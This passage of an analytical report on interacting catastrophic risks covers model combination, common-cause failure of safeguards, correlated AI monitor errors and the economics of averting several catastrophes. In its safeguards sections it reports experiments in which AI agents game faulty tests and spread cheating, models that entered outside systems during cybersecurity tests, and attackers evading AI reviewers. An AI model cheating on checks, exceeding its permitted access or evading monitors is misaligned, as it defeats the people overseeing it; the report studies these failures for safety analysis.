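AI companies use safety frameworks to decide when a model is capable enough to need stricter safeguards. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's framework, published in 2023, defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objects that several models, each below the danger threshold, might exceed it together. An attacker could combine models that had each passed their safety tests, or automation in many parts of the economy could add up to a danger that no single system poses. The definition also excludes indirect harm, such as a war that begins with an AI arms race.

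An example shows how the first of these could happen. Suppose that a dangerous task has four steps and that a company restricts any model with more than a 10% chance of completing all of them. One model has a 90% chance of success at each of the first two steps and a 5% chance at each of the last two. A second model has these chances reversed. Either model alone completes the task about 0.2% of the time, so the company restricts neither. But a user who gives each step to the model that is better at it succeeds about 66% of the time.

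Combining models works because they have different strengths. If both were good at the same two steps, the chance of success would stay below 1%, even when both tried every step. Combining models also doesn't help with a step that none of them can do, such as physical laboratory work.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to general intelligence. It describes a "patchwork AGI", a network of AI agents that can together do any task people routinely do, although no single agent can do them all. In a small-scale example, four agents produce a financial report. One finds company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. Some AI products already work this way. A patchwork AGI could develop slowly as agents gain skills, or suddenly when someone introduces a better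 system for dividing the work.

Testing agents one at a time would not detect this. Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking whether networks of agents can routinely solve tasks that none of their members can solve alone, and how fast that ability grows. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact, but warns that the results might not carry over to the real world.

### What evidence would show that interaction adds risk

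Critics can fairly object that these accounts are hard to prove wrong. If a collapse would confirm that stress had been building, and a calm decade would only mean that it still was, no observation could count against the theory. Kasirzadeh considers the related objection that accumulative risk is too complex to predict, and replies that the complexity is realistic and is a reason to improve monitoring and simulations. But monitoring can test the theory only if the theory predicts something that might not happen. The Cascade Institute's distinction between triggers and stresses helps here. Triggers are largely random, but researchers can measure stresses in advance and check whether similar triggers do more damage where stress is higher.

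The best data so far measure how often crises coincide. In *Dynamics of the polycrisis*, Louis Delannoy, Alexandre Verzier and colleagues (2025) counted six categories of shock, including climate disasters, economic crises and conflicts, in 175 countries from 1970 to 2019, and how often two shocks struck the same country in the same year. These coincidences became more common until 2000, then levelled off or declined, depending on the region. This is evidence against the popular view that crises increasingly coincide, although Delannoy and colleagues think changes in reporting may explain part of the pattern.

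The earlier rise isn't evidence of interaction either. If two independent kinds of shock each become twice as common, they coincide four times as often. Delannoy and colleagues say that coincidence doesn't imply causation. They left out the shocks' severity because the records were too inconsistent, so their data can't show whether two shocks do more damage together than apart.

Measuring that requires a comparison of similar places, some with both crises, some with one and some with neither. If H is the harm compared with places that had neither, the interaction is

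H(both) − H(first alone) − H(second alone)

If a blackout alone causes 100 deaths, a disinformation campaign alone causes 20, and the two together cause 300, the interaction accounts for the remaining 180. A negative result would mean that the crises dampened each other. The places being compared have to be similar because a badly governed country may both suffer more crises and cope worse with each one. Analysts also have to avoid counting the same harm twice, as Bales warns. If the 100 deaths already include some from riots that disinformation made worse, the sum of the separate harms is too high and the estimate of the interaction is too low.

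Such comparisons are easier because triggers are random. Some earthquakes strike a country just after another emergency, and others in quiet times. If emergency services respond more slowly to earthquakes that follow another emergency, and more people die in them than in others of the same size, this would support Bales's claim that one crisis uses up the capacity to deal with the next. If the response is just as good or better, this would support the view that societies learn from shocks.

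Researchers can test combinations of AI models before a crisis occurs. They can choose harmless tasks that require the same skills as dangerous ones, then give these tasks to each model alone and to all the models together. The difference in success rates would measure how much capability the combination adds, but not how likely anyone is to use it to cause a catastrophe.

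## Safeguards and AI systems that fail together

Any one safeguard can fail, so companies and regulators usually want several. Defence in depth means combining safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. A nuclear power station, for instance, has reliable equipment, monitoring that detects faults, and an emergency plan in case the first two are not enough.

If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, their failure probabilities multiply, so all three fail together only 0.1% of the time. Ten such safeguards would all fail together once in ten billion times. But if they always fail in the same situations, the chance that all ten fail is still 10%, the same as for one safeguard.

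### Common-cause failure

Engineers have a simple model for the cases in between. K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. It splits each safeguard's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from a shared cause that disables every safeguard at once, and the rest are independent. If there are n safeguards and each fails with probability q, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

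((1 − β)q)ⁿ + βq

With three safeguards, a q of 10% and a β of 10%, the first term is about 0.07% and the second is 1%, for a total of about 1.07%. That is more than ten times the figure for independent safeguards, even though nine-tenths of each safeguard's failures are still independent. Adding safeguards shrinks only the first term, so the total can't fall below 1%. The model may overstate the risk because it assumes that a shared cause disables every safeguard, when a real one may disable only some.

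Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause of failure into a root cause and a coupling factor. Suppose two pressure sensors read from the same pipe and debris blocks it. The debris is the root cause, and the shared pipe is the coupling factor that lets it disable both sensors. Engineers can keep the pipe clean or give each sensor its own pipe. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, suggests using protections that measure different physical quantities or run on different power sources. For AI safeguards, the coupling factor might be the same training data, the same underlying model or the same team of engineers.

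Engineers often estimate β with a checklist of 37 questions from the safety standard IEC 61508. It gives values of 1% to 10% for sensors and for the valves or switches that act on their signals. Rausand and Lundteigen note that the scores seem a bit arbitrary. The scores are also for industrial hardware, and β could be much higher for safeguards built from similar AI models.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

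Several AI companies say they practise defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether the techniques for making AI systems behave as intended would fail in the same conditions. They chose seven techniques:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).** People judge a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer.
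- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).** Another AI model does the judging, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation.** A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate.** Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering.** Researchers find and alter the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty.
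- **Scientist AI.** This proposed system would explain and predict but not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification.** A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and the combined results train a stronger system.

A failure mode, as Dung and Mai use the term, is a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. The first of their seven is that developers refuse to pay the "safety tax", meaning the extra cost or lost performance. The others are that AI capability becomes extreme or jumps, that models learn early to feign good behaviour, that AI systems collude, that narrow training causes broad misbehaviour, that checking work is not much easier than doing it, and that safety training carries over badly to new situations. Their table, with "yes" where a technique is vulnerable, comes to this:

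| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Feigning | Collusion | Narrow training | Checking | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
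| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have five failure modes in common, and the last two are rated the same on every failure mode. Dung and Mai conclude that techniques that are easy to adopt share almost all their failure modes, so relying on them together is risky. They attribute the overlap to a shared method of first training a model on a vast body of text and then adjusting its behaviour.

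The table and the text are inconsistent in places, and the inconsistencies remain in Dung and Mai's 2026 conference version. The text lists high capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, where the table has "unclear". It also describes iterated amplification as possibly prone to feigning and collusion, which would raise that technique's failure modes from two to four. The table rates representation engineering as low-cost, but the discussion rates its cost as moderate and omits its weakness in new situations. By the table, then, one low-cost technique has only two failure modes, so the main conclusion holds for the three feedback techniques but not for all low-cost techniques.

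These entries are theoretical judgements that Dung and Mai made by reasoning about how each technique works, with support from published research. They call the analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. They also set out to examine general failure modes that many techniques might share, which makes overlap more likely to appear. A "yes" doesn't show how likely the condition is or how often the technique would fail in it, so nobody can calculate β from the table.

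Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with representation engineering because, for every failure condition except new situations, at least one of the two still works. But the combination works only if the conditions arise one at a time. If AI systems both feign good behaviour and collude, the feigning could defeat representation engineering and the collusion could defeat debate.

### Models that make the same mistakes

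*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 AI models on ordinary tasks. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern continues, better models will fail less often, but a larger share of their failures will coincide.

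Random guessing is a weak baseline, because a tempting wrong answer would attract people too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares language models with human forecasters. The forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means that the errors rise and fall together perfectly. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Correlation on this scale removes most of the benefit of a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

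k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would have produced fewer than one such item. Some items were simply hard, but that explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

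Redundancy can still help when failures overlap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote the same program and made many of the same mistakes. This time AI agents wrote 48 versions, and each was run on a million test cases. At least two versions failed together on 429 cases, whereas about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Many versions had made the same geometry error. Taking the majority answer of three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst trios each failed 419 times, which looks like the minimum number of failures that the beta-factor model predicts when versions share a fault.

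Of these studies, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) comes closest to testing a real safeguard. Two AI reviewers each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both, which corresponds to a β of nearly a half. A fixed set of rules and an AI reviewer failed almost independently. None of these studies tested safeguards against a catastrophe, but companies do use models like these to monitor other models.

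### When one failure leads to another

The beta-factor model leaves out cascades from one AI system to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to study how cheating spreads among them. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

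Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had passed, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Part of the difference from lone agents comes from the instructions, because team members also read that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. A third of them cheated before the record contained anything. A later experiment isolated the effect of exposure by changing only the number of accepted cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the model that Vaid used most, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1.

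Catching the cheats did not fully stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, let each agent see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread.

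Cascades like this can make safeguards fail together much more often than they would if they were independent. If three agents each cheated 7% of the time independently, all three would cheat about 0.03% of the time. If the first still cheated 7% of the time, but the second and third each followed it 94% of the time, all three would cheat about 6% of the time.

However, Vaid's design made cheating more likely to spread. Fourteen of the experiments used copies of one model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat, so a team of different models might stop the spread. Cheating also didn't always persist. In the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, although in another experiment many agents cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation.

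Similar behaviour has appeared without a planted cheater. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents assigned to prove mathematical conjectures. One found a flaw in the automatic grader that let fraudulent proofs pass. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that bad behaviour also spread among OpenAI agents through a message board. It cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the board influenced them.

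In 2026, models from several developers also entered outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents, and CNN and The Indian Express reported others involving Meta and Google. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models then discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

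Two safeguards failed in Anthropic's cases, the isolation of the test and the models' restraint, and the failures were probably not independent. Testers who trust the isolation have little reason to worry about telling a model that nothing is real, but a model told this is less restrained if the isolation fails. To estimate β from such incidents, analysts would also need to know how often one safeguard failed while the other held.

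### Intelligent adversaries

Most of these figures come from situations that nobody chose in order to defeat the safeguards. An intelligent adversary, whether a person or a misaligned AI system, would search for situations in which otherwise unrelated safeguards fail together, so a correlation measured on ordinary cases might be almost irrelevant. This objection matters for the invented example because an AI system that escapes control (A) and a person who engineers a pandemic (B) could both be such adversaries.

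The objection is right about evidence that safeguards fail independently. Yang's fixed rules and AI reviewer rarely missed the same action, but Yang warns that this result offers no assurance against an attacker who adapts. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that satisfies them, then look for wording that also gets it past the AI reviewer.

If two safeguards often fail together when nobody is trying to defeat them, they will probably fail together at least as often when somebody is. More overlap also shortens an attacker's search for an attack that gets past every safeguard. Suppose an attacker tries 100 unrelated attacks on three safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks. If the safeguards are independent, the chance that at least one attack gets past all three is about 10%. If 10% of each safeguard's misses are shared by all three (a β of 10%), the chance is about 66%. A longer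 search gives defenders more chances to notice the attacker, unless the attacker can practise in private.

Safeguards that take different resources to defeat are more promising than ones that only make different mistakes. The same clever wording might deceive two AI monitors, but it wouldn't give an attacker a laboratory or the skill to work in one. Analysts can assess this independence by asking what an attacker would need at each step, even when they can't measure how correlated the safeguards' failures are.

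### What one more safeguard is worth

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), everyone recommends layers of protection but "nobody says what a layer is worth". The invented example can supply an answer for made-up numbers. Suppose that some AI system is certain to try to escape within twenty years and that one existing safeguard fails to stop it 10% of the time, which gives the 10% risk of A. A regulation then requires more safeguards with the same failure rate. The remaining risk depends on the share of failures with a common cause:

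| Safeguards in place | Independent | 10% of failures shared | 50% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 5.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 5.00% |

For A alone, a second safeguard prevents 30.6 million expected deaths if failures are independent, but about 16 million if half of them are shared. A third safeguard prevents about 3.1 million if failures are independent and about 0.8 million if half are shared. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would therefore overstate the value of the second safeguard by a factor of nearly two, and of the third by nearly four.

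The same mistake leads analysts to undervalue a safeguard that the shared cause doesn't affect. Suppose three safeguards are in place and 10% of their failures are shared, so the remaining risk is 1.07%. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would prevent about 230,000 expected deaths. One that also fails 10% of the time, but independently of the others, would prevent about 3.3 million, nearly 15 times as many. An analyst who treated the first three as independent would predict less than a tenth of that benefit. Halving the probability of the shared cause instead would prevent 1.7 million expected deaths.

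Regulating only the number of safeguards encourages companies to add cheap copies of the ones they already have. Regulators could instead require companies to test their safeguards together and report how often they all fail on the same case. A different kind of safeguard may cost more, but in this example it is worth about 15 times as much as a copy.

All of these estimates assume that a new safeguard leaves the old one as reliable as before. But a company might take less care because it now has a backup. Suppose half of all failures are shared and, after the regulation, each of two safeguards fails 20% of the time instead of 10%. The chance that both fail is then 11%, higher than the 10% risk with the original safeguard alone.

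## Why several large policies have to be chosen together

Policies can affect one another's value even when the catastrophes they address share no causes or safeguards and neither makes the other more likely. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed that this happens when policies are non-marginal, meaning that their costs or benefits are large enough to change the whole economy. Removing one catastrophe makes people expect to be richer, and they will then give up less to avoid the next one.

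### Two catastrophes that each halve consumption

Martin and Pindyck begin with an example with two dates, today and a later one. Consumption today is 1. Unless the government acts, two catastrophes will certainly strike by the later date, and each will halve consumption. Later consumption is therefore 1 if the government averts both, a half if it averts one, and a quarter if it averts neither. Averting a catastrophe costs a fixed share of consumption at both dates.

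The benefit is society's willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption it would give up to be rid of a catastrophe. That share depends on how much more a dollar is worth to people when they are poorer, which economists describe with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, η. If η is 2, the utility of consuming C is −1/C, and halving consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. If η is 4, halving consumption makes it sixteen times as valuable.

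With η at 2, welfare is −1 − 4 = −5 if the government averts neither catastrophe. If it averts one and gives up a share w of consumption, welfare is −3/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 40%. If it averts both, welfare is −2/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 60%. Society would give up 40% of consumption to avert either catastrophe and 60% to avert both, which is less than the sum of 80%. If only one catastrophe existed, society would give up 33% to avert it. The other catastrophe raises this to 40% by making the future poorer.

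Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each policy passes an ordinary cost-benefit test on its own, because averting one catastrophe is worth 40%. But the government does best by averting exactly one. Welfare is −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both, though averting both is still better than doing nothing. Once one catastrophe is averted, averting the other is worth only 33%, less than it costs.

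### Benefits add and costs multiply

In the full model, consumption grows steadily and several types of catastrophe strike at random. Each type has its own average frequency and range of severity, and strikes independently of the others. Every strike permanently lowers consumption by some fraction, and the same type can strike again. The government can eliminate a type by imposing a permanent tax, τ, on consumption. Willingness to pay, w, is the highest tax worth paying to eliminate one type while the others remain.

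For η above 1, Martin and Pindyck convert benefits and costs into utility:

B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1

When η is 2, these become w/(1 − w) and τ/(1 − τ), so a willingness to pay of 50% gives a B of 1. B is greater than K exactly when w is greater than τ. The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest score, where the score is

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

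Martin and Pindyck summarise this as "benefits add, costs multiply". The formula for welfare is −1/((η − 1)R), where R is a fixed amount that depends on growth and impatience, minus one term for each type of catastrophe. Benefits add because eliminating a type removes its term from R and leaves the others unchanged. Costs multiply because each tax takes a share of what the other taxes leave, so two taxes of 10% leave 81% of consumption.

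If the government is already going to avert catastrophe 1, it should also avert catastrophe 2 only if

B₂ / K₂ > 1 + B₁

The ordinary test requires only that this ratio exceed 1. If the government has already adopted several policies, the ratio must exceed 1 plus the sum of those policies' Bs.

In this model, the first policy raises the hurdle only by making the future safer. Its cost, K₁, does not appear in the formula, because a tax that takes the same share of consumption at all times does not change the share people would pay for something else. The hurdle would therefore rise just as much if the policy were free. This differs from Martin and Pindyck's explanation, which attributes the higher hurdle partly to the first policy's cost leaving people with less to give up.

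Small policies interact too if there are enough of them. The working-paper version, Martin and Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2014), points out that averting a great many identical catastrophes would use up nearly all consumption. In the published version's example, averting each catastrophe is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. Even if there are hundreds of them, the government should avert only 17 if η is 2, nine if η is 3 and six if η is 4.

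### Choosing the best policy first

A government might try to deal with this by adopting the best policy, then the next best, and stopping when nothing more passes. Martin and Pindyck show that this can lead to the wrong set. Suppose η is 2 and there are three policies. A large one costs a third of consumption and is worth half, so K is 0.5 and B is 1. Two smaller ones each cost 20% and are worth 37.5%, so K is 0.25 and B is 0.6. The possible scores are:

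| Policies adopted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One small | 1.28 |
| Large | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| Large and one small | 1.39 |
| Both small | 1.41 |

When η is 2, a score of 1.33 is as good as a permanent 33% rise in consumption. A government that chose one policy at a time would start with the large one, add a small one and stop at 1.39. It would have to drop the large policy to reach the best set.

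Ranking the policies by B/K would give the right answer here, because the ratio is 2.4 for the small policies and 2 for the large one. But that method can fail as well. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, one policy has a B of 8 and a K of 0.4, and the other has a B of 36 and a K of 4. The ratios are 20 and 9, but the second policy alone scores 7.4, while the first alone and the two together each score 6.4.

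In general, an analyst has to compare every set of policies, which means 128 sets for seven policies, but a computer can do that instantly. Analysts can also discard any policy that costs more than the willingness to pay for it alone, because it never belongs in the best set. This works only if willingness to pay takes the other dangers into account. In the two-date example, an analyst who studied each catastrophe in isolation would value averting it at 33% and reject both policies at a cost of 35% each, although adopting one of them is best. Single-risk estimates can therefore lead a government to do too little as well as too much.

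### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven potential catastrophes. The average loss and the cost in this table are shares of consumption, and "WTP" is willingness to pay:

| Catastrophe | Strikes per year | Average loss | Cost | WTP, η = 2 | Avert? | WTP, η = 4 | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | yes | 30.9% | yes |
| Climate | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | no | 18.0% | yes |
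| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 6% | 3% | 8.6% | yes | 14.1% | yes |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | yes | 7.9% | no |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | yes | 9.6% | yes |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | yes | 8.2% | no |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | no | 2.0% | no |

All seven policies pass the ordinary test at both levels of risk aversion, but the best set contains five of them when η is 2 and four when η is 4.

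Climate replaces bioterrorism among the chosen policies when risk aversion (η) rises because a climate catastrophe is rare and severe, while bioterrorist attacks are ten times as frequent but much milder. Higher risk aversion gives more weight to severe losses, so it nearly quadruples the willingness to pay to avert a climate catastrophe but less than doubles the figure for bioterrorism. It also raises the B/K that each policy needs to be chosen. When η is 2, climate has a B/K of about 1.2 and would need 1.45 to join the five chosen policies. When η is 4, climate is chosen because it has a ratio of 6.2 and needs about 4.0, while bioterrorism is left out because it has 2.9 and needs 4.8.

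Martin and Pindyck's inputs are very rough. For nuclear terrorism, they averaged one estimate of a 50% chance over ten years with others of about 5%, and their 2% cost of averting a mega-virus is a guess. They describe the numbers as speculative and use them mainly to show how the method works.

On these numbers, using the ordinary test does little harm. If η is 2, averting all seven catastrophes is as good as a permanent 27% rise in consumption, and averting the best five is as good as a 28% rise. Using the ordinary test loses about 0.9% of consumption when η is 2 and 1.9% when η is 4. These losses are large for a whole economy, but far smaller than the loss from doing nothing.

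### An AI policy and a pandemic policy

The same rule applies to a hypothetical AI case with η at 2. Suppose a government adopts an AI policy worth 30% of consumption and is also considering a pandemic policy, which costs 3% of consumption and is worth 4% while the AI danger remains. The two dangers are statistically independent.

The AI policy has a B of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so the hurdle for the pandemic policy is 1.43. The pandemic policy has a B of about 0.042 and a K of about 0.031, for a ratio of 1.35, so it is worth adopting by itself but not once the AI policy is in place. With the AI danger gone, people would pay 2.8% of consumption to avert the pandemic, which is less than the cost. If η were 4 and each policy by itself were still worth the same share of consumption, they would pay only 1.4%.

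The order in which the government considers the policies doesn't change the answer. A government that already had the pandemic policy should drop it after adopting the AI policy, although keeping it would cost only about 0.17% of consumption. A pandemic policy with a much higher B/K would easily pass. For example, B/K is about 9 on Martin and Pindyck's figures for a mega-virus.

The model can also handle one policy that reduces several dangers. If the same policy would avert nuclear and biological terrorism, Martin and Pindyck treat the two as one catastrophe that is sometimes nuclear and sometimes biological, and whose frequency is the sum of the two frequencies. The policy's benefit is then the sum of the two Bs, compared with a single cost. A policy that prevents only a fraction p of a catastrophe's occurrences has a benefit of p × B.

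Suppose a rule restricting access to dangerous AI models costs 3% of consumption and prevents a tenth of AI catastrophes and half of pandemics. If the government has adopted no other policy, the rule's B is 0.043 + 0.021 = 0.064, about twice its K of 0.031. If the government counted only pandemics, it would reject the rule, because B would be 0.021, which is less than K.

This method works less well for cascades. An analyst could add a combined crisis as another type of catastrophe with its own severity. But each type has a constant frequency, so the model can't represent an AI crisis that makes pandemics more likely for years afterwards.

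### Assumptions behind the hurdle

The higher hurdle disappears if η is exactly 1 (log utility). Losing a given share of consumption then reduces utility by the same amount whether people are rich or poor, so other catastrophes don't affect willingness to pay, and the ordinary test is correct for every policy. In the two-date example, people would pay 29% to avert either catastrophe, whether or not the other existed. If η is below 1, averting one catastrophe makes averting the other more valuable. Martin and Pindyck say that research in finance and macroeconomics usually puts η between 2 and 5, but they regard its value as partly a choice for policymakers.

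The form of the costs matters just as much. Martin and Pindyck assume that a policy takes a fixed share of the level of consumption. They acknowledge in footnotes that the ordinary test would again be correct if benefits and costs changed the growth rate of consumption instead. Each policy would then add one term to R and subtract another, and the government should adopt it whenever the first term was larger. They consider their own assumption, which is also the usual one, more realistic.

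An AI policy could reduce either the level of consumption or its growth rate. If the economy is growing steadily, a one-off delay of a year lowers later consumption by about the same share at every date, so it reduces the level. A permanent rule that slowed innovation every year would reduce the growth rate, and the loss would keep increasing.

Costs could also add instead of multiplying, with each policy taking a percentage of the original level of consumption. Martin and Pindyck note that this would make it even harder to justify several policies at once. If an AI policy had already taken 20% of consumption, a pandemic policy costing 3% of the original level would take 3.75% of what was left.

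In the basic model, governments decide once and for all whether to eliminate a catastrophe entirely or leave it alone. Martin and Pindyck also consider partial reductions and still find the higher hurdle. In Tsur and Zemel's *Coping with multiple catastrophic threats* (2016), governments can adjust their efforts continuously, and a neglected danger can grow. Each year's spending can then be small even if the total is large. In their model, the best policy for two identical threats may still differ markedly from the best policy for one.

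The model also limits how severe catastrophes can be, because R must stay positive for welfare to be finite. With the distribution of losses that Martin and Pindyck use, the average loss from each type must be below 50% if η is 2 and below 25% if η is 4. Even catastrophes that each meet this limit can make R negative when combined. If η is 4, this would happen after adding an AI catastrophe that is as severe as their climate catastrophe and has about a 5% chance per decade. The formula would then give no usable answer for any of the policies.

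### Catastrophes that kill people

In the 2015 model, catastrophes reduce consumption, so Martin and Pindyck first convert deaths into lost consumption. For example, they treat a pandemic that kills 3.5% of people as a 17.5% fall in everyone's consumption. In *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, Pindyck and Martin (2017) model deaths directly, treating each death as a cut in the victim's consumption large enough to match the value of a statistical life. If that value is seven times lifetime consumption and η is 2, the cut is 87.5%. Killing 5% of the population is then as bad as lowering everyone's consumption by 26%.

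With η at 2, society would pay 26.5% of consumption to avert a deadly pandemic, 15.3% to avert nuclear terrorism and 35.7% to avert both. The amount for both is still less than the sum of the separate amounts, but the simple rule for choosing policies no longer holds, because a deadly catastrophe leaves some people dead and others alive. Analysts have to calculate welfare separately for each set of policies.

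Pindyck and Martin do this for ten combinations of assumptions, with each policy costing 5% of consumption. Averting both catastrophes is usually best. In all ten cases, the ordinary test leads to the same choice, since every policy left out of the best set is worth less than 5% by itself. These cases therefore show that willingness to pay can't be added across catastrophes, but not that the ordinary test leads to bad decisions.

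The effect of background risk can still be large. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, estimate that society would pay about 10% of consumption to avoid future pandemics, or 18% if pandemics have become more frequent. The risk of severe recessions accounts for more than a third of each figure. They caution that the value of a statistical life may be too high for deaths on this scale. Multiplying this value by the US population gives about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's GDP over the next 40 years. Lowering the value of a statistical life from seven times lifetime consumption to two or three reduces willingness to pay to between 4% and 9% of consumption.

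Economic studies of AI risk often consider one danger at a time. Jones cites Martin and Pindyck's work on valuing averted catastrophes but models only one policy. An Australian Treasury lecture on extinction risk (2026) discusses AI and bioterrorism as separate case studies. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that society would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to eliminate a 10% risk of extinction from AI. If η were 2 and Martin and Pindyck's rule applied, a policy worth that much would raise the hurdle for every other policy to 3.3.

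But the rule does not apply to extinction, because the model assumes that catastrophes can recur and that someone always survives to benefit from the next policy. In the invented example with two risks, either loss of control (A) or a pandemic (B) would kill everyone, so removing one makes removing the other more valuable. If the risks are independent, cutting the risk of B from 10% to 9% is worth $30.6 trillion while A remains and $34 trillion if A is eliminated.

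The cost of the first policy also matters, because poorer people will pay less to reduce their risk of death. Martin and Pindyck cite estimates that the value of a statistical life falls by 0.5% to 0.6% when income falls by 1%. If eliminating A made everyone 20% poorer, that value would fall by 11% to 13%, and the cut to B would be worth about $30 trillion. This is nearly the same as before, because the two effects almost cancel out.

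## What an abrupt change in risk does to a policy estimate

In Jones's model, a little more spending on safety always reduces risk a little. If risk instead jumps at a threshold, a policy's value depends mostly on how close the world is to that threshold, and two policies that each look nearly useless alone can be worthwhile together.

### Four things called discontinuity

Writers on AI use "discontinuity" for at least four things. One is a jump in capability, when a new AI system is far better than expected from past trends. Researchers can check the historical record for such jumps. A jump leaves governments less time to react, but it doesn't necessarily cause harm.

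Harm can also jump when capability doesn't. Suppose AI models get steadily better at guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Nobody dies until a model is good enough for some novice to finish, and that last improvement may add more harm than all the earlier ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes threshold effects as the most compelling argument that capability itself will jump. For example, asking a model to reason in steps helps only once the model is large enough. The paper still predicts that such thresholds will matter little, because many fields have them and sudden progress is rare. Even if that is right about capability, harm could still jump, because it also depends on attackers, defenders and institutions.

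Some changes are hard or impossible to reverse. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people lose a skill when AI exercises it for them. In the model, once AI capability passes a critical level, a small improvement causes a sudden loss of the skill, and taking the AI away doesn't bring it back. Requiring people to keep practising a little preserves a disproportionate amount of skill. But a change can be irreversible without being abrupt. *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of melting ice sheets, which people can't restore but take far longer than a human lifetime to disappear.

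Lastly, growth can be fast without being abrupt. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year without jumping. An analyst who knows the doubling time can extrapolate fast growth, but can't locate a threshold by fitting a trend to the years before it.

From here on, "abrupt change" means a jump in risk at a threshold, whether or not capability jumps too.

### How a safe state can disappear

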